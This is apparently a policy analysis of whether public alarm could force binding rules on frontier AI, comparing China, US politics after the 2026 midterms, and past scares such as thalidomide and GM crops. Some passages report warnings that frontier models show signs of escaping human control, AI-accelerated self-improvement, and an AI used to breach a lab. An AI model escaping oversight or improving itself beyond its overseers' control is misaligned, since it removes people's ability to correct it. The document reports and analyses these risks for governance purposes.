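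Official guidance in China addressed loss of control early. The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned it in the first edition in 2024 and in more detail in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The third edition, from September 2026, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Xi himself had already called for systems of law, monitoring and emergency response at the World AI Conference in July, to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

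In September the Global Times reported a warning from Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity before the end of this decade, and Guangming Online, another state outlet, republished the story (translated by Cowhig in *2026* (2026)). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing rejecting the American alarm as "fearmongering", and argues that the government worries more about people using AI to disrupt society. Chinese policymakers were still already preparing for some of the same risks (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)).

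On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the national planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law and create safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate basic and comprehensive AI legislation") notes that the country still has no national law specifically on AI. Wang gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had already said in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft AI law that year. Several groups of scholars have since published their own drafts, so a lack of proposals does not explain the delay.

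### The essay in Qiushi

Thirteen days after that announcement, the journal Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

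Qiushi is the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn which views are acceptable. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. Lower-level regulators can also learn from Party media what to focus on, as they did from the People's Daily articles on Toutiao. An official or scientist who wants to work on loss of control can now cite Qiushi, which makes the subject much safer to raise.

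But more than four years passed between the September 2017 articles and a finished rule on algorithms. The Qiushi essay commits the state to even less than the planning agency did. It contains no deadline, computing threshold, testing requirement or call to slow down. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines but also room for industry to experiment, and suggests that countries start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The passage on keeping AI under human control repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word. The warning about survival is one sentence in a long essay, much of which is about poorer countries' lack of access to AI and complaints about export controls.

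According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The timing also suggests a diplomatic purpose, since Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting gives few details.

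### Four comparisons with democracies

| | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put an issue on the agenda | Party leaders and regulators; scholars, companies and journalists within limits | The president, legislators, states, companies, campaigners; voters in some places | Mainly ministers | The Commission proposes laws; Parliament and governments amend them |
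| How fast a rule follows | Months for a CAC rule; no AI law after three years of preparation | Weeks for an executive order; about a year for some state laws; no federal statute on frontier AI | No frontier AI law; the government postponed its bill | More than four years from the first draft to duties on general-purpose models |
| How far the public can block or reverse it | No competitive elections or independent courts; criticism may soften a draft | Elections, lawsuits and local ballots | Elections and lawsuits | Elections, national governments and EU courts |
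| What cannot be said | Challenges to Party rule; calls for unauthorised protest | Very little by law, though test results may be secret | Little, with stricter libel law | Little, with limits on hate speech |

The difference in speed between China and democracies is partly a difference between executives and legislatures, and the US Congress is the main outlier. The CAC finished a rule on generative AI eight months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 33 months after it. But the Trump administration took Anthropic's models off the market within days of learning about a possible flaw, and China's legislature has been as slow as any other on a general AI law. On companion chatbots, China went from draft to enforcement in under seven months, and California went from bill to enforcement in about a year.

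The bigger difference is in the public's power to stop something. American voters rejected data centres in 40 local contests in a single day, and residents of a Chinese town could not do the same. People who object to a CAC draft can send comments, but officials can ignore them. Investors may have more leverage. After another regulator proposed limits on spending in online games in December 2023, shares in Tencent and NetEase plunged, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the next month.

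Chinese media can discuss the risk of human extinction from AI. In October a mainland news site republished an interview with the French policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe, who cited a 20 percent risk of AI destroying humanity and wanted China and the United States to slow their race (张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, or "If AI had a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). But Chinese critics of AI can't build an independent movement. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study of social media posts that censors often allowed criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to gather.

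Chinese officials seem to respond to the possibility of unrest. In a 2016 study, Jidong Chen, Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help on the websites of 2,103 counties, and officials were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened collective action. This may help explain why the authorities gave the riders new protections while arresting their organisers.

### What censorship hides

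Researchers may never learn of the outcries that censors removed, so counting only the visible cases makes the government look more responsive than it is. The riders' story also suited officials who were already moving against large platforms, and state media amplified it, so some of what looked like public pressure may have come from officials. Most drafting takes place in private, and the best evidence on it comes from advisers' recollections.

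Polls are not a very good measure of public concern about AI in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. If those figures are accurate, Chinese leaders face much less demand for strict rules than American leaders do. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes. In a 2019 study that let Chinese respondents answer indirectly, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg estimated that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Questions about chatbots are less dangerous to answer, so the error is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

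## When has public alarm forced binding rules on a technology before?

Thalidomide, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and social media all alarmed the public, but governments imposed strict new rules on only some of them. People who expect alarm about AI to produce strict rules often cite the American drug law of 1962, which followed the thalidomide disaster. Studying only laws that followed a scare can suggest that alarm is enough, because alarm preceded all of them. A fairer test is to choose technologies that alarmed the public, regardless of what governments did next.

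### Thalidomide

By the late 1950s, companies were selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe in pregnancy.

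Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought companies overcharged and misled patients. Industry lobbying had blocked his bill, according to Capital & Main. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive the bill. The Washington Post put Kelsey's story on its front page on 15 July. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had sent 2.5 million tablets to doctors for trials. About 20,000 patients had received the drug, and 17 American babies had birth defects linked to it.

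FDA officials drafted new provisions for Kefauver's bill, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously on 2 October. President John F. Kennedy signed it eight days later, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, and they needed the agency's approval before selling it. Before the law, they could start selling a drug if the agency failed to act within 60 days.

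The thalidomide scandal got the bill passed but had less influence on its contents. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the old law had already let Kelsey stop it. The new requirement to prove that drugs were effective came from Kefauver's longer campaign. His measures to increase price competition, which the industry disliked, had mostly been dropped by the final vote, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

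Critics still regard the law as an overreaction. The FDA approved an average of 46 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year in the decade after it, although some of the drugs that accounted for the drop presumably didn't work. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, so the animal tests the law encouraged could have missed the danger.

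### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The roughly 2 million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Investigators found no detectable health effects, but public fear of nuclear power grew.

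The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every commercial reactor, so it could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. It published an action plan in May 1980. Over time it demanded better equipment and operator training, required plants to report significant events immediately, and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. The industry also created its own body to police plant operators, since an accident at one company's plant could ruin the other companies.

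The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the commission's critics, activists who opposed plants such as Diablo Canyon in California, had already taught themselves to diagnose technical faults. It also describes a Republican Congress targeting this safety culture in the 1990s, so even binding rules can come under pressure once people stop worrying.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to stop such experiments until they could assess the dangers. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

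The following February, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued these guidelines in June 1976, matching each type of experiment to a level of containment. At the highest level, researchers worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

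Asilomar is famous as a success of self-regulation, but scientists also had a financial reason to follow the guidelines, because the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money. Lynch and Vogel point out in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that the guidelines did not cover companies' own experiments and therefore mattered less as private research grew.

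The conference set off "scare headlines", according to Time's *DOOMSDAY* (1977), and Senator Ted Kennedy held hearings two months later. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to stop the research at Harvard, warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory". The city council debated a total ban on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

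Harvard and MIT agreed to pause their riskier experiments while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. This ordinance and similar ones in several other towns contradict the National Library of Medicine's account, which says that no proposed legal control ever became law.

Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. A federal law seemed imminent between 1976 and 1978, but none passed, according to NDSU's *The Recombinant DNA Debate*. Many scientists lobbied against the bills. Laboratory experience also suggested that the dangers were much smaller than people had feared, which is why the NIH relaxed its guidelines. The lack of a statute isn't obviously a failure, because the evidence had changed.

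### Genetically modified crops

American genetically modified (GM) soybeans first reached Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year, the British government had announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease. The officials who called GM crops safe had said the same about beef, though GM crops had nothing to do with BSE. Strong opposition to GM food in Britain rose from 29 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in 1998. When the seed company Monsanto ran an advertising campaign there, the share of consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44 to 51 percent.

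European law made it easy for governments to act on this mood. Under a 1990 directive, nobody could sell a GM crop without approval, and any member state could object. The last approval came in October 1998 (Wüger, 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). In June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had full rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, but applications stalled. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that a "general de facto moratorium" had lasted until August 2003 (USTR, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). The EU adopted a stricter directive in 2001 and the labelling and tracing rules in 2003.

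In the United States, 81 percent of people in a January 1999 poll wanted mandatory labels on GM food. Members of Congress introduced a labelling bill that November, but it did not pass. The FDA required no special label because it judged the food itself rather than the production method. By then, more than half of American soybeans were genetically modified.

However, Americans may have favoured labels without being alarmed. In a 1995 survey, 21 percent of them considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 57 percent of Germans and 85 percent of Swedes. In August 1999, only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food.

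Lynch and Vogel reject the idea that Europe restricted GM crops to protect its farmers, who grew few soybeans and whose main organisations often supported the crops. They also doubt explanations based on food culture, since the United States usually had the stricter health and environmental rules until the mid-1980s. They put more weight on the BSE scandal, the growing power of EU institutions, and green and consumer groups. The French Greens, for instance, joined the government in 1997 and helped reverse its support for GM crops.

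Business was also divided in Europe. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) finds that campaigns there broke up the coalition of producers, while American farmers, seed companies and food companies stayed united. British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients from their own brands because they gained little from using the ingredients and risked losing customers. Europe also had fewer jobs at stake, since its biotechnology companies employed about 39,000 people, compared with 153,000 in the United States (Just Food).

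Congress eventually passed a labelling law for genetically modified food in July 2016, weeks after Vermont's took effect. Food companies wanted a single national standard, and the federal law overrode Vermont's and let them use a scannable code instead of words. American consumers, 81 percent of whom had wanted labelling, had waited 17 years for this weaker version.

### Social media after 2016

Alarm about social media grew after Russia used Facebook to influence the 2016 American election, and again in 2021, when a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on teenagers. Congress held many hearings, and in 2024 the Senate overwhelmingly passed the Kids Online Safety Act, but it stalled in the House (KFVS, *Congress lags on kids’ social media protections*, 2026). In March 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill on children's privacy (Fortune, 2026). The Kids Online Safety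 Act became part of the dispute between the two chambers over the KIDS Act (Campbell, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*, 2026). Neither of the two Senate bills seems to have become law.

Senator Josh Hawley blames the industry's money and thinks only parents who have lost children can overcome it (The Washington Times, 2026). But bereaved parents have campaigned for years, and companies are not the only obstacle. Child-safety groups object to overriding state laws, and White House officials disagree about how many state AI laws a deal should override (Axios, *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the House package as an attempt to control people's browsing and private messages (McKinney, *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, 2026).

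Congress has passed a few narrower laws, such as a 2018 law on online sex trafficking and a 2024 law ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business. The courts have done more. Children and Screens (2026) reports a $27 million settlement between major platforms and a Kentucky school district. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's argument that judges and juries have become the platforms' main regulators. The EU and Britain faced many of the same worries and passed broad laws in 2022 and 2023, so the technology could be regulated.

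### What separates the cases

| | Thalidomide, US | Three Mile Island | Recombinant DNA, US | GM crops, EU | GM crops, US | Social media, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes, without detectable injuries | No | Not from GM crops, but BSE had damaged trust | No | Scandals, but no single disaster |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, though platforms dispute the cause |
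| Bill already drafted | Yes | Not needed | Not at first | An approval law was in force | Not at first | Yes, from 2022 |
| Existing regulator | Yes | Yes | Only for federally funded research | Yes | Yes, but it saw no special danger | Yes, with limited powers |
| Divided industry | Little sign of it | No | Scientists disagreed; few companies yet | Yes | Mostly no | Partly |
| Election at stake | Midterms five weeks after the vote | No clear sign | No clear sign | Greens entered several governments | No clear sign | No clear sign |
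| Binding rules | Federal statute | Stricter agency rules | Local ordinances and funding conditions | Moratorium, then strict laws | None until a weak law in 2016 | A few narrow laws |

A disaster helped bring about strict national rules in both of the American cases that ended in them, but Europe restricted GM crops without one. The presence of victims explains even less, since Three Mile Island led to strict rules without any victims, and social media has had victims without leading to such rules. Election timing also explains little, because Americans vote for Congress every two years and almost any scare comes shortly before an election. The approaching midterms may have encouraged the unanimous vote in 1962, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

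The cases differ most clearly in how much new law the alarmed side needed. The NRC could write its own rules, and European governments only had to withhold approvals. Supporters of federal rules on recombinant DNA, GM labels and social media needed Congress to pass a statute. Kefauver did too, and he succeeded only with a bill already drafted, an expert agency in place and thousands of children injured.

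Five technologies are too few to prove any of this, since other combinations of the six features would fit them equally well. Several entries in the table are also judgements, and anyone making them already knows how each case ended. Famous scares are probably more likely to have led to laws than forgotten ones, such as the worry in the early 2000s that tiny self-copying machines would consume the planet. A larger sample would therefore probably include more cases where alarm did not lead to binding rules.

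### Research on disasters

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares a wider range of focusing events: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He finds that news coverage and the extent of the damage are both associated with more attention to the problem afterwards, according to a summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. In a later article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019), Birkland and Schwaeble stress that the effects of such events vary over time and across policy areas.

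Public alarm over two oil spills had different results in Congress. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Legislators had been debating liability for spills since the 1970s, so they already had plenty of draft text. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and released far more oil. The House passed a drilling-safety bill about two weeks after BP capped the well, when pictures of gushing oil had gone from the news, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department still tightened its drilling rules, using powers it already had.

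Public attention often fades before a legislature acts, and a new crisis can make it fade faster. In a 2008 article, Birkland found that the focus on terrorism after September 2001 had reduced attention to natural disasters and weakened the government's ability to manage them, which became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. His book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) argues that governments improve as they gain experience from several events. If that applies to AI, one accident might produce a hearing or an emergency order, but it could take several to produce good rules.

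### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear precedents dominate proposals for governing catastrophic AI risk, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review that also draws warnings from them about what won't work. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates its rules after accidents, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI often describe the first catastrophe as final. On that view, waiting for an AI equivalent of the thalidomide disaster before making rules would mean acting too late.

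The counterargument is that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, so regulators can learn from them as they did from near misses at reactors. This works only if a serious failure would resemble the earlier, smaller ones. The Three Mile Island accident offers some hope, because it did almost no physical harm but caused enough fear to change the rules.

Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for alarm about a harm that has not occurred. More experience with that technology made people less worried, whereas some officials became more worried about AI in 2026 as models got better at finding software flaws. Governments also have less financial control over AI than the NIH had over biology, since private investors fund most frontier models.

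Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem for AI than it was for most of these technologies. Newton notes that most industry leaders think hugely powerful systems may arrive within two years. Congress passed the thalidomide law less than three months after the Post's story, but the EU took almost five years after its last GM approval to finish its new rules.

Newton also warns that companies can move data centres to other states or countries, "or even into space". This is a good objection to local building bans, but a weaker one to rules on sales. European law applied to soybeans Monsanto sold in Europe even if they were grown in Iowa, and the EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. However, models that anyone can download are harder to stop at a border than shipments of soybeans.

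Whether a technology needs approval before release may matter more than any of this. Nobody could sell a GM crop in Europe without permission, so political deadlock kept new ones off the market. American and European developers generally don't need permission to release an AI model, so during a deadlock over AI they can keep releasing models.

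## Under what conditions could public opinion force binding rules on frontier AI?

Public opinion forces a rule when a legislature enacts something that company heads, party leaders or the president would otherwise have stopped. If they all wanted the rule anyway, voters deserve little of the credit. By that standard, the public has forced some towns to block data centres, but it has not clearly forced a strict rule on frontier models.

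Earlier successes and failures suggest six conditions that would make a binding rule on frontier AI more likely in Washington. The table shows how to check each one.

| Condition | How to check it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience that costs politicians votes | Opponents of AI rules do worse at elections than similar members of their own party who support them | Not shown |
| A drafted bill | One text with enforceable duties has sponsors in both chambers and leaders willing to schedule it | Partly met: several rival texts |
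| A focusing event with a clear cause | Investigators trace serious harm to the public to a frontier model | Not met |
| A divided or acquiescent industry | A leading developer supports the actual text, and no well-funded campaign opposes it | Partly met |
| Agreement on preemption | The House and Senate versions treat state laws the same way | Not met |
| A willing president or a veto-proof majority | The president promises to sign the text, or 67 senators and 290 representatives support it | Not met |

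Some of these conditions matter more than others. A law can pass without much salience, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. But every federal law needs a text and either the president's signature or a veto override. States can ignore the last two conditions unless Congress preempts them. In November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors of AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

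### Did AI cost anyone votes in November?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with the party, as Hanson reports in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026). In the House they led 260 to 173 on 4 December, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026).

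Campaigns evidently thought AI could move some votes. Hashim and colleagues cite an analysis by the advocacy group Tech Oversight of the messages that the House Democrats' campaign committee posts online for outside groups to use. The messages mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns test their messages, so their choices are better evidence of what moves voters than advocacy groups' claims. However, much of this material attacked tax breaks for data centres, so it is weak evidence of demand for rules on models.

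Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent heavily on the debate over AI. Gage counted about $72 million in spending by AI-focused groups. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money went to primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counts $50.7 million in primary spending, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

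The groups opposed to strict regulation did badly in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, counts this as the group's only competitive race and Gage counts three, but the group lost all of them by both counts. The groups in favour of regulation did better, mainly because more of the candidates they supported were Democrats. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either camp lost.

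That is why the effect of AI is hard to isolate. Suppose that Republicans everywhere lost eight points compared with the previous election, and that one of them lost an extra point because of an attack over data centres. Nobody could find that point in the result of a single race. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that year, so Andrews might have won in South Carolina without a slogan. Commander reports that Trump partly conceded that the war in Iran might explain the losses, and that other Republicans blamed petrol and grocery prices. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. This could be true, because worry about data centres overlaps with worry about electricity bills, but the results can't confirm it because of that overlap.

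A primary is a cleaner test because all the candidates belong to the same party. When Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him, and its rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million to help him, according to Stan. Despite Public First's larger spending, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending may have helped defeat an opponent, but the winner was not an industry ally.

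Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, so supporting AI regulation was not enough to protect them. But campaign groups often choose candidates who are already at risk of losing, and there were too few of these races to prove much. The best test would compare Republicans who supported AI rules with Republicans in similar districts who opposed them.

The elections may still change how members of Congress behave, because the threat of campaign spending now looks weaker. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. It received no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The day after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election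 goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Much of the $250 million was crypto money, but a nervous legislator may not distinguish it from AI money.

### From audits to a pause

Congress already has proposals that go beyond audits and transparency, including approval of the most powerful models before release, strict liability (which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful) and moratoriums on data centres. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, proposed a tax programme in August to protect workers from AI.

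The most drastic proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field). In a September poll, 68 percent of voters supported the bill, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), published by the progressive news site Common Dreams. The poll probably overstates demand for a pause, since many people prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one. But it does suggest that supporting the bill would not be politically ruinous, though many members of Congress might have assumed it would be a year earlier.

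A pause would be much harder to write into law than a reporting duty. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert interviewed by Newsweek, is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for a federal pause across the whole industry. Congress could create one, but it would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it and find a way to detect secret training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it included China, which he thought unlikely. Without such a pause, he wanted strong regulation to pace development in democracies and tighter chip controls to slow China.

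The number of proposals is a problem because Democrats disagree about which to adopt. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, and others who would begin with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Another group supports the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits. "There is no plan", a party insider told them. If Kingdon was right about ready-made solutions, disclosure and audits have a big advantage, since three states have already written and passed the text.

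### Danger without a disaster

No event in 2026 changed the law on frontier AI the way thalidomide changed drug law. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials because of what it might do. In September, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and got access to many of its algorithmic secrets, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The cause was clear enough, but the victim was an AI company, which probably drew little sympathy from voters.

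Two days after the election, the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to develop them. The report frightened many safety researchers, who worry about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI can train a better successor without human help. But METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A technical report without its best evidence sways the general public less than a visible event would, though this one may have had more influence on specialists. In November Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that made recursive self-improvement a separate category of catastrophic risk.

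### Companies that ask for rules

Industry opposition had weakened a lot by the autumn. In September the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, whereas in 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI had fought SB 1047. But supporting legislation in general commits a company to very little, as Schumer's forums showed in 2023. A company could sincerely want a federal law and still try to remove its approval requirement or liability rules. The condition would be fully met only if companies supported a particular text after seeing its penalties.

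A law that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped negotiate might be a good one, but it would be weaker evidence that public opinion had forced binding rules.

That support is most likely to break down over preemption. Trahan's new draft sets a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development. A floor removes the safety groups' main objection to a federal law, but also the companies' main reason to want one. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the election results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though the results could also bring a federal standard. California's new proposals may push the companies towards a compromise, because each strict state law makes federal preemption more valuable to them.

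### How many Republicans would have to agree

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |

These numbers assume that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill. An override would need one more Republican for each Democrat who defects. The House figures also assume that Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs. If Democrats won both, they would need 28 Republicans for an override. With the 261 seats that an early estimate gave them, they would have needed 29.

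The votes of four Republican senators seem winnable. Josh Hawley has already co-sponsored a bill on federal testing, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader in 2026, was reportedly working on an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though they were far from a deal in October. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with 51 votes, but there would be little point if the president would then veto the bill.

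Eleven is far more difficult, because a quarter of the Republican senators would have to publicly oppose Trump. Congress overrode only one of Trump's vetoes in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which members regarded as essential. The Senate voted 81 to 13 to override it in January 2021. Supporters of AI rules might therefore do better to attach them to a bill that Trump can't easily reject than to send him a separate one.

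Casar and Jacobs's tax programme could also pass in a budget bill, which the Senate can approve by simple majority without facing a filibuster. The rules for such bills exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so a duty to test models would probably not qualify. Trump could still veto a bill passed by either route.

### Will a strong bill pass in early 2027?

The boldest published forecast is Hashim's (2026) *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election. He suspects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, which would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and have narrower preemption. He argues that Democrats now need to compromise less, that defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump, and that members have less reason to fear the industry's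 campaign money. He also thinks Trump might sign, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who recommended the current policy, while AI companies tone down their opposition.

The argument about Congress is fairly strong, but the one about Trump is weaker. AI companies had already asked for federal legislation in September, and Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He later sounded friendlier to guardrails but was still rejecting strict regulation two weeks after Hashim's forecast. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on AI risks and begun work on incident reporting. These efforts could lead to some rules, but they could also give Trump a reason to say no law is necessary.

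The timing looks optimistic too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took eleven months from introduction to signature, with almost no opposition. Every bill from the current Congress will have to start again in January, and the Democrats have not chosen a bill. They may not want a quick deal. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge politicians on whether they managed to do anything about AI. This gives Democrats a reason to pass a law, but if Trump vetoed a popular bill, they could also campaign on the veto.

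A federal law on disclosure, incident reports and perhaps audits seems much more plausible by the end of 2027 than an approval requirement does by the spring. A serious accident could change that quickly, because officials' fears moved Trump's government in June more than polls had.

### Laws that reassure without protecting

Public pressure can also produce a law that does very little. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that many regulatory laws calm the public while organised interests keep most of what they had. Frontier AI seems especially vulnerable to this because hardly anyone can tell whether a 60-page safety framework makes a model less dangerous, whereas a voter can see whether a town has stopped a data centre. Congress could require companies to publish such frameworks, call the law an AI safety act, and get credit for it while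 public attention moves elsewhere.

Some popular remedies would also work badly. A kill switch is easy to explain at a rally, but a company could use it only on models running on its own servers, not on copies that other people have downloaded. A data-centre moratorium would address complaints about electricity and water but wouldn't require safety tests. Still, Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. This might slow AI development or just move it to other countries.

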